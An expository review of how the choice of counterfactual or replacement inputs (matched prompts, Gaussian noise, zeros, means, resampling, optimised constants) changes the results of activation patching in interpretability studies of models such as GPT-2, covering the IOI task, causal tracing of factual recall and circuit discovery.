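# How the choice of counterfactual inputs shapes the results of activation patching

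## How a patching experiment works and where the counterfactual input enters

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on some input, replaces the activity of one part with activity from somewhere else, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. If the output changes a lot, that part counts as important. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

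The replacement activity can come from a similar prompt, a prompt with random noise in it, or an average over many prompts, or it can be zero. Results depend on this choice, and papers often leave it implicit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes in passing.

### Transformers, logits and the IOI task

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this vector starts a running total. Each layer reads the running total, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing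 itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

Attention heads move information from one token position to another, so the vector at the end of a sentence can hold information about a name near the beginning. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple artificial neurons) transform the information at a single position. Because attention heads and MLP layers only add to the stream, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its final state as the sum of the input vector and the outputs of every attention and MLP layer. (The sum leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates things slightly.) At the last position, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to be the next token.

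A component here means any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in activation space.

Much of the patching literature uses a simple grammatical task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) using GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model mainly by logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

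*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy, 79.7%, for the same model on the same task. This is probably because a model can give Mary a higher probability than John and still rank some third word above both. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the correct name got an average probability of only 49%. To answer correctly, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is.

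Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. In this one, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers leave its components running normally, replace everything outside it, and check how closely the output matches that of the full model. The choice of replacement therefore affects tests of whole circuits as well as tests of single components.

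### Three runs and a score

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, works through a simple case. The original input, which many papers call the clean prompt, is the IOI sentence ending "John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary". The counterfactual input, or corrupted prompt, is the same sentence ending "Mary gave the bag to", with the answer "John". Only one word differs. The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

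1. Run the original input and store the activation of every component.
2. Run the counterfactual input and record the output.
3. Run the counterfactual input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from run 1, and record the output.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest. To put the results on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the logit difference:

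score = (patched − counterfactual) / (original − counterfactual)

Suppose the Mary-minus-John difference is +3 on the original input and −3 on the counterfactual. If restoring one head raises the difference on the counterfactual run to +1.5, the patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original value.

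The score can be misleading. A patch that breaks the model so that it favours neither name gives a logit difference of 0, which scores 0.5 in this example. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about such false positives and advise checking the logits of the two answers separately. The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-2 small has a few heads that push against the correct name, and restoring one of them can make the score negative. If the model behaves almost identically on the two inputs, the denominator is close to zero and the score can become very large, as Barez and colleagues point out.

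The choice of names can also introduce error. GPT-2 small has a built-in bias towards "John" of about 1 logit, a third of the total difference on Nanda's prompts. Nanda removes this bias by running each pair of names both ways round and averaging the results.

In his example, Nanda patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patching at the second subject (the word that differs between the prompts) restores the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment therefore shows where the model carries information about the second subject. It doesn't show how the model works out that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name.

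That limitation follows from the arithmetic. The counterfactual input sets the baseline in the formula and determines which activations differ between the two runs. If a component has the same activation on both inputs, patching it changes nothing, so it scores exactly 0 no matter how much the model depends on it.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, puts original activations into the counterfactual run. It shows which components are *sufficient* to restore a behaviour. Researchers can also put counterfactual activations into the original run, which is called noising and shows which components are *necessary* to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that denoising and noising can identify completely different components.

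Say that components P and Q both feed a third component, R, and that only R acts on the output.

In the AND case, R works only if P and Q both have their original values. Noising any one of P, Q or R breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three. Denoising only P or only Q does nothing, because the other still has its counterfactual value. Denoising R restores the output, so denoising finds R but misses P and Q.

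In the OR case, R works if either P or Q has its original value. Noising only P or only Q doesn't change the output, because the other is still intact, so noising identifies only R. Denoising either P or Q restores the output, so denoising identifies all three.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up AND circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random English words as the counterfactual, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the two input words, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Patching the neuron alone is enough to restore "Prize" because its stored value comes from the original run, where the head had already copied "Nobel". When a late component passes a denoising test, its stored value may already include the effects of everything upstream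 of it.

Real models can contain OR-like structure. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that normally copy the name in the IOI task, other heads that had not been copying it took over. Such backup tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which it compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would make the disabled component look weaker than it is, though still visible. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised one-block model. When several components each carry enough signal to flip a decision, patching in any one of them flips it, but removing just one through the weights does not necessarily do so.

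Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER, in which R sums its inputs. Noising and denoising each find every part of an ADDER. They also observe that most circuit discovery methods rely on noising, so published circuits probably omit some redundant paths. They propose running both directions and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER. This works only if the two searches use comparable thresholds. Otherwise some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

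### The replacement values

A second prompt is only one source of replacement values. These are the main options:

- Zero: set the component's output to a vector of zeros.
- Mean: use the component's average output over some reference set of prompts.
- Gaussian noise on embeddings: add random noise to the input vectors of the key tokens and use the activations that result.
- Matched pair: use the component's output on an input that differs in one intended respect, such as which name comes second.
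- Resampling: use the component's output on another input, drawn at random from a stated distribution.
- Optimised constant: use the single fixed value that does the least damage to the model's performance on the task.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for an activation. Wang and colleagues found that using it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier component's average output as a fixed offset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero in its main experiments, with a second round using means as a check.

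A mean activation depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts that used the IOI templates but had three unrelated names (such as "John and Mary ... Charlie"), because an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that one of the names is repeated.

For the noise method, Zhang and Nanda set the size of the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. This method usually runs in the denoising direction. The noised prompt is the counterfactual input, and the researcher looks for components that undo the noise's effect.

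Li and Janson (2024) introduced the optimised constant in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. There is no formula for its value, so researchers have to search for it. The implementation in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean on the task and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Researchers normally insert zeros, means and optimised constants into the original run, so patching with them is a form of noising and has the same weakness on OR structures.

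The terminology is inconsistent. Li and Janson use "resample ablation" to mean a random draw from the task prompts, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses it for the value on a paired counterfactual prompt, which is a different experiment and can give a different result.

### Two components and four replacements

The differences are easier to see in a toy model with two components that write directly to the logits and nothing downstream to compensate for them. On every IOI prompt, component A adds 3 to the logit of every name and doesn't change the logits of other words. Component B adds 2 to the logit of the correct name and subtracts 2 from the logit of the other name in the prompt. In the original prompt, the correct name is "Mary" and the other name is "John".

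Each name is correct in half of the task prompts, so B's contribution to each name averages zero. On ordinary text, where the next word is rarely a name, A adds only 0.3 to each name on average, and B's contribution again averages zero.

The experiment then replaces each component in the original run and measures how far the metric drops. The first two columns of numbers use the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "the". The last two use "Mary" minus "John".

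| Replacement value | A, Mary − "the" | B, Mary − "the" | A, Mary − John | B, Mary − John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 2.7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Swap of the two names | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Under the first metric, zeroing A removes the full 3. Replacing A's output with its task mean removes nothing, because the output is the same on every task prompt and so already equals that mean. Swapping the names also removes nothing, because the swapped prompt still calls for a name. Replacing the output with its mean over ordinary text removes 3 − 0.3, or 2.7. A therefore appears more important than B under zeroing, but a researcher using the task mean or the name swap would leave A out of the circuit.

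B's numbers also change, but for a different reason. Zero and the means remove B's support for "Mary", a drop of 2. The swap replaces that support with support for "John", so B now subtracts 2 from "Mary" and the total drop is 4. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) provides a scale for this, with +1 for the original signal, 0 for no signal, and −1 for the inverted signal. Zero and the means move B one step down that scale, and the swap moves it two. Li and Janson would call the first step deletion, the loss of information, and the second spoofing, the insertion of information that points somewhere else.

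With resampling from the task prompts, about half the draws have "Mary" as the answer and change nothing, and the other half have "John" and cause a drop of 4. B's average drop is 2, the same as under the task mean, although no single prompt gives a drop of 2.

With the metric changed to "Mary" minus "John", A's drops become zero. A adds the same amount to both names, so it cancels out of the difference under every replacement. B's drops double, because B acts on the two names in opposite directions. Heimersheim and Nanda count A's kind of cancellation as a merit of the logit difference, since it lets a researcher study how the model chooses between the names without also measuring whatever makes it produce a name. That is a good reason to use the metric, but it also means that the choice of metric can rule A out before anyone has chosen a replacement value.

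All the entries in the table are correct. A adds 3 to the logit of every name on every task prompt, and without it the model might well answer "the". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, advise using zero if the IOI circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and a mean if the researcher wants to take that decision as given. But a researcher who reports a single figure for A's importance has to choose between 3, 2.7 and 0.

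## The case for natural, closely matched prompts over noise

Matched prompts and noised prompts can point to different components, and the best-known disagreement between them is about where language models keep facts.

### Noise and the search for stored facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of a model that recalls facts, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and 1,000 prompts that it could complete correctly. Their method, causal tracing, is denoising with a noised prompt as the counterfactual input. They added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", in the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". Then they restored one original activation and measured how much of the lost probability of "Seattle" came back.

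"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" set the noise at three standard deviations of the embeddings and drew ten noise samples for each prompt. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss.

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to find out which kind of layer was responsible. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. When they restored early hidden states but held the later MLP outputs at their noised values, most of the recovery disappeared. Holding the attention outputs at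 their noised values did not have this effect.

From this they proposed that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this with ROME, a method that inserts a new fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer.

There is a good case for noise, mostly because it is practical. A researcher only has to know which tokens name the subject, so the same procedure works for all 1,000 prompts in the study. One of those prompts is about where Madame de Montesson died. A matched prompt would need another person whose name has the same number of tokens and who died somewhere else, and the model would have to give that place correctly too. Noise also avoids introducing a second answer. Replacing the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower removes information about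 Seattle but adds information about Paris, which the restored component then has to counteract.

Meng and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the kind of noise. They tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, uniform noise, and noise on one extra token after the subject. The early MLP site appeared each time, though some effects were smaller. Noise of only one standard deviation changed the output too little to be useful. These checks are reasonable, but none of them compares noise with natural prompts.

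### Counterfactuals that are real inputs

Matched prompts were in use before causal tracing. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used them to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1.

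To see which components carried this change, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one neuron or attention head to the value it had taken on the "man" prompt. They called the resulting change the indirect effect. For the direct effect they did the reverse, changing the word in the prompt while holding the component at its old value. Much of the effect ran through relatively few components. Because both prompts are ordinary English, the patched value is one that the model produces in normal use, and the researcher knows which way it ought to push the answer. (The swap removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, so the pair isn't perfectly matched.)

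*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) develops that last advantage further, using the example of a network that adds three numbers. To test whether a location in the network holds the sum of the first two, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and any other number is evidence against it.

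Noise can't provide a test like this, because when a location holds a noised sum, a researcher can predict only that the answer will get worse, not what the network should output.

Geiger and colleagues used activation patching on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model based on BERT, an earlier transformer, reached 88% accuracy, and its internal states partly matched the step-by-step logical procedure that had generated the labels. An older type of network reached 46%, and its internal states showed no such match.

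### The same facts under noise and under swaps

Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods. They called the matched-prompt method symmetric token replacement, because it swaps the key tokens for related ones and keeps the number of tokens the same. They used data from Meng and colleagues to build 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served as the original in one experiment and as the counterfactual in another. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49%.

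They then restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but with swaps the peak barely stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, and a gap remained when they measured logit difference instead of probability. The smaller GPT-2 large showed a similar pattern.

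Restoring a window of several layers at once explains some of the peak. When Zhang and Nanda restored one layer at a time, neither corruption method gave a strong peak in the middle layers. They also compared restoring layers together with adding up their single-layer effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in Meng and colleagues' work, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, and restoring several at once may also keep corrupted information from getting through. Either way, a peak at layer 16 reflects the effect of restoring a band of layers around it.

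Swaps gave stronger evidence for one part of the original claim, that the last subject token is special, even though they gave weaker evidence that the middle MLP layers are. Zhang and Nanda also compared the total effect at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens. Measured by probability, the ratio was 4.33 under swaps and 1.74 under noise. Measured by logit difference, it was 1.22 and 0.77.

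Zhang and Nanda suspect that the peak is higher under noise because noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Noise may also raise the peak by damaging information that a swap preserves. The Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are both landmarks in cities, so after one is swapped for the other, patching a component that contributes only this shared information restores nothing. If this accounts for much of the difference, the higher peak correctly measures the effect of restoring a broader set of information. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

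### Noise and swaps on the IOI task

Zhang and Nanda ran the same comparison on GPT-2 small with 500 IOI prompts. They corrupted the second "John" either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with "Mary". Then they restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

The table shows how many heads were detected in each class of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In their terms, duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads reduce attention to it, name movers copy the other name, and negative name movers make that other name less likely. KL divergence, the third metric, measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens differs from the one in the original run.

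| Class (heads in class) | Logit difference: swap | Logit difference: noise | Probability: swap | Probability: noise | KL divergence: swap | KL divergence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name movers (2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate token (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Induction (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

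Zhang and Nanda stress that the two methods detect different sets of heads under every metric. But under logit difference, the metric they recommend, noise detects every head that the swap detects, plus one more. On these counts alone, it would be hard to call noise the worse method.

The better evidence against noise comes from looking inside the corrupted runs. Head 10 in layer 0 (0.10) normally helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first. Zhang and Nanda detected it as hurting performance when they used noise with probability or KL divergence as the metric. Logit difference also gave it a negative effect, but a smaller one. The swap did not produce this negative effect. Under noise, the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. They suggest that a head in the first layer is especially vulnerable to noise because it reads the noised embeddings directly.

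On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary", the correct name. After the swap, the pattern was the same with the names reversed. Under noise, the heads put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John".

Zhang and Nanda interpret the split as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. Another possible explanation is that the name movers still work but the model can no longer identify which name is repeated, which should produce a roughly even split. The two names together still get 0.47 of the attention.

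Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Zhang and Nanda restored the original outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. After a swap, this recovered the full logit difference (a score of 1.04) and nearly restored the name movers' attention. After noise, the score was only 0.49, and the attention stayed abnormal. If noise had only erased the information about which name was repeated, restoring that information should have worked about as well as it did after the swap, so the noise must have damaged something else. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in a small model, but this experiment is probably the strongest part of it.

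### Results on other tasks

The evidence against noise looks stronger in the greater-than task, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. For the swap, Zhang and Nanda replaced "45" with "01". With logit difference as the metric, this picked out heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4, the first four of which earlier studies had found by more elaborate methods. Noise also found 7.10 and 9.1, but most of its other detections changed with the metric. For example, it marked head 6.1 as harmful under logit difference and as helpful under probability. The earlier studies had used the same "01" prompts, which makes their agreement with the swap less impressive but doesn't affect the finding that the noise results were unstable.

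When the task was to complete a Python function's documentation, noise again gave messier results than matched prompts under logit difference, but both methods found the two most important heads under every metric.

Zhang and Nanda also tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on short arithmetic problems. For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers produced a peak across the MLP layers up to four times as sharp as noise did, the reverse of the pattern in factual recall. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. So noise doesn't always inflate peaks, and Zhang and Nanda say they don't claim that the noise results on factual recall are illusory or overly inflated.

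Some of the differences between noise and swapped prompts come from other choices, such as the metric. In the IOI experiment, swapping prompts missed a negative name mover when the metric was probability. The swapped prompt left the original answer with a probability of only 3%, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 points. The missed head lowered it by 2.2, just short of the detection threshold. Noise left the answer at 13%, so it could fall further. With logit difference as the metric, swapping prompts also detects the head.

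The choice of words to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and swaps, and changing the words changed the circuit each method found. Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Both methods then found all three name movers, except that swaps found only one when the metric was probability. Neither method found any S-inhibition heads. With logit difference as the metric, noise and swaps now detected the same five heads.

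Zhang and Nanda recommend using swaps where possible and keeping noise for cases where the tokens can't be aligned or no analogous token exists. Later researchers have followed this advice, sometimes with more confidence than the evidence supports. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), a study of models that process both images and text, credits Zhang and Nanda with showing that noise can produce illusory results, though they had only called this conceivable. More usefully, the study builds pairs of semantically related images, which makes swaps possible outside text as well. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies a model that writes mathematical formulas, also cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason to avoid noise. It replaces operators such as sin with related ones instead.

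Researchers still use noise where prompts are hard to pair. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) adds it to whole passages of an analyst's presentation, at the usual three standard deviations. In some conditions the noise barely changed the answer, which made the recovery scores unstable, so the study capped the most extreme values.

### What became of the factual-recall claim

Critics challenged the editing results first. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was strongest outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet the edits worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's editing success, and adding the tracing result for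 each fact raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that there was little left to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It did best on an artificial problem called Fact Forcing, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer to a *noised* prompt.

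Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where a representation carries information about the fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override it, which may be possible at many layers. They found a similarly poor match between the two when they located facts by zeroing representations instead of adding noise. The poor match is therefore not a reason to prefer swaps.

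It does weaken the support that ROME gave to the original claim. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, add to the doubt with an experiment on truthfulness. They searched for the best possible edit to 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and it worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. But edits optimized the same way for 16 randomly chosen heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own. Truthfulness isn't factual recall, and they didn't use patching to choose the heads, but it's hard to see why a successful edit to one MLP layer should be much stronger evidence for localization.

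Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-ran causal tracing in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and questioned whether the prompts test recall at all. A model can guess, for example, that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. GPT-2 XL correctly answers 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of facts released by Meng and colleagues, but Saynova and colleagues judged that it probably relies on such shortcuts for 510 of them. They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text, and traced 1,000 prompts of each kind.

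Tested separately, only exact recall prompts showed a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, which supports the original hypothesis in the case where it should hold. But a mixture of recall, shortcuts and guesses, about a third of each, also showed the peak, even though the shortcuts and guesses didn't show it on their own. An average over a dataset can therefore completely hide the differences between these kinds of prompts.

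The claim also depends on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found the early MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In a follow-up, however, holding those attention layers at their noised values barely reduced the recovery. Choe and colleagues then zeroed several layers at a time and again concluded that attention mattered more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the familiar MLP site in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, although the effect is weaker and more spread out.

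An MLP layer can be too coarse a unit. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of a layer's many sub-networks, called experts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored whole layers in two such models, then the contributions of single experts. They did this at the last token of the prompt, so they didn't test the claim about the subject's last token. In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of its layer's average effect. In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active experts in its layer, and only the pair of experts that the model had used stood out.

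All of these re-tests made their counterfactual inputs with noise. They can show whether the pattern holds in other models and on other kinds of prompt, but not whether the middle-layer peak would still appear if the subject were swapped for another instead.

Lu and colleagues did control for the possibility that any clean activation might improve a noised run, whatever fact it carries. They took the restoring update from a different fact. The matching update raised the logit difference by 0.463, while the mismatched one lowered it by 0.032. At least for that expert in Qwen3, the recovery depended on the particular fact.

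Some evidence for early MLP layers also comes from patching in activations from a real input. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer factual questions about pictures. They first used a fast approximation to patching with noise, which they could add to names and images in the same way. When the underlying language models read the name of the thing in the picture, early MLP and attention layers were active, as Meng and colleagues would predict. This early activity was missing in three models that did poorly with pictures.

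Venhoff and colleagues then took questions that these three models got wrong but their underlying language models got right. They copied the early MLP outputs from the language model's run on the name into the vision-language model's run on the picture. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

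## The case for averages, resampling and optimised constants

In the toy model, swapping the names made component B look twice as important as replacing its activation with zero or a mean did, because the swap also supplied evidence for "John". A researcher who only wants to know what the model loses without B has reason to use a replacement that removes information without adding evidence for another answer. Researchers usually call this ablation.

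Li and Janson show how much the difference can matter. Their example is a classifier that receives one of two inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69 (ln 2). If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

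A replacement can also distort the model's output without favouring a particular rival answer. It may conflict with information that other components still carry, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson count this as spoofing too.

### Averages over a reference set

An average keeps whatever is the same across the prompts it covers and removes whatever varies, so the choice of prompts determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues called their three-name prompts the ABC distribution. Averages over these prompts keep the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but lose the identity of the names and any sign that one is repeated. Averages over IOI prompts would keep the repetition, so a head that only marked it would look unnecessary even if the model needed it for the task.

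Wang and colleagues also computed a separate average for each template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another. Li and Janson encountered a problem with averaging by position when they reproduced the method. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last position is just its own activation, so the ablation fails to remove information about that prompt. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

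### Resampling and causal scrubbing

A component's average activation may be a value it never takes on any real prompt. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) objected to zeros and means partly for this reason, and argued for resampling instead.

A component can sensibly be said not to matter for a task if the model doesn't need the component's output to match the current prompt, though it may still need that output to look normal. Replacing the output with the component's output on a randomly chosen prompt tests this, because the values keep their usual distribution but lose their connection to the right answer. It would be too strict to require that the model never use the output at all. A researcher could then test the claim by replacing the output with enormous numbers, which would wreck the model even if the component had nothing to do with the task.

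Replacing a component's output with zero or its mean also removes variation, which can hide what the component does. Suppose a model has a spare part that takes over only when the main part's output is zero, as might happen if developers randomly switched parts off during training. Zeroing the main part activates the spare, so the main part looks useless, whereas resampling the main part's output leaves the spare inactive and performance falls.

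Redwood Research built resampling into a test of complete hypotheses about how a model works. One example is a model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D checks whether at least one of those two is above 3, and neither component C nor the third number matters.

On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3 both times. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one input can therefore stand in for its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input at all. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, making every kind of replacement that the hypothesis allows and choosing at random among the inputs that qualify. The hypothesis passes if the model's average loss stays about the same. Redwood Research notes that some incorrect hypotheses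 will pass as well. (Causal scrubbing has since found a place in a wider theory: Geiger (2025) describes it, activation patching and causal tracing in the common language of causal abstraction, the approach behind the number-adding test described earlier.)

Resampling is better at testing whether a component matters than at measuring how much. If a component carries nothing relevant to the IOI task, it makes no difference that many of the randomly drawn prompts have a different answer. If it does carry something relevant, the damage comes both from losing that information and from inserting information that favours a wrong answer. Li and Janson also point out that the IOI templates differ in sentence structure, so a random prompt differs from the original at nearly every position, and resampling does a lot of damage. The greater-than task has only one template, and resampling does relatively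 little damage there.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) cite Redwood Research's argument in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* when they choose replacement values for ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. They pair each original prompt with a corrupted one on which the task is absent, such as a greater-than prompt whose first year ends in "01", so their values aren't purely random draws.

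ACDC starts with the whole model and works back from the output. It replaces the value of one connection at a time with that connection's value on the corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a set threshold. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

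Conmy and colleagues report that the search methods they tested were "very sensitive to the corrupted distribution". Two of their test cases were tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it used corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zeros, possibly because zeroing exposes parts whose output is the same on the original and corrupted inputs. Patching from one input to the other can't detect those parts.

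Zeros did worse in a different check, in which Conmy and colleagues ran the searches on a reset network that lacked the trained ability they were looking for. With zeros, two rival search methods still found subnetworks that seemed to reproduce the network's behaviour, which suggests that these methods are prone to finding circuits that don't exist. One of the two also did this to some extent with corrupted prompts.

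The dispute is older than activation patching. To find out which pixels or words a model relied on, researchers blanked them out, replaced them with averages, added noise or resampled them, and critics objected that the model had not been trained on such inputs. One response was to replace a pixel with a value sampled to fit the surrounding pixels. Li and Janson doubt that this can work for internal components, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that the model never produces.

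### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? To answer it, they look for the best replacement that carries no information about the prompt. Optimal ablation fixes component A at the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the task, M(x) is the model's normal output, M_A(x, a) is its output with A held at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. E is the average over task prompts. The loss remaining at a* measures A's importance.

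They argue for treating this as the canonical choice by comparing two replacements that both carry no information about the prompt. If one does more damage than the other, the missing information can't explain the difference, because both remove all of it. The extra damage must come from spoofing, so the least harmful replacement gives the cleanest measure of deletion.

A random replacement drawn independently of the prompt also can't give a lower expected loss than the best constant, a*. Its expected loss is an average of the losses that the individual values would give, and none of those is lower than the loss at a*. Zeros, means and resampling therefore all give a loss at least as high as a* does. If the output depends linearly on the component and the loss is squared error, a* is the mean.

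Optimal ablation provably gives the lowest number, but the proof doesn't show that this number measures the component's importance. Li and Janson accept that there may be no rigorous way to single out one measure as correct.

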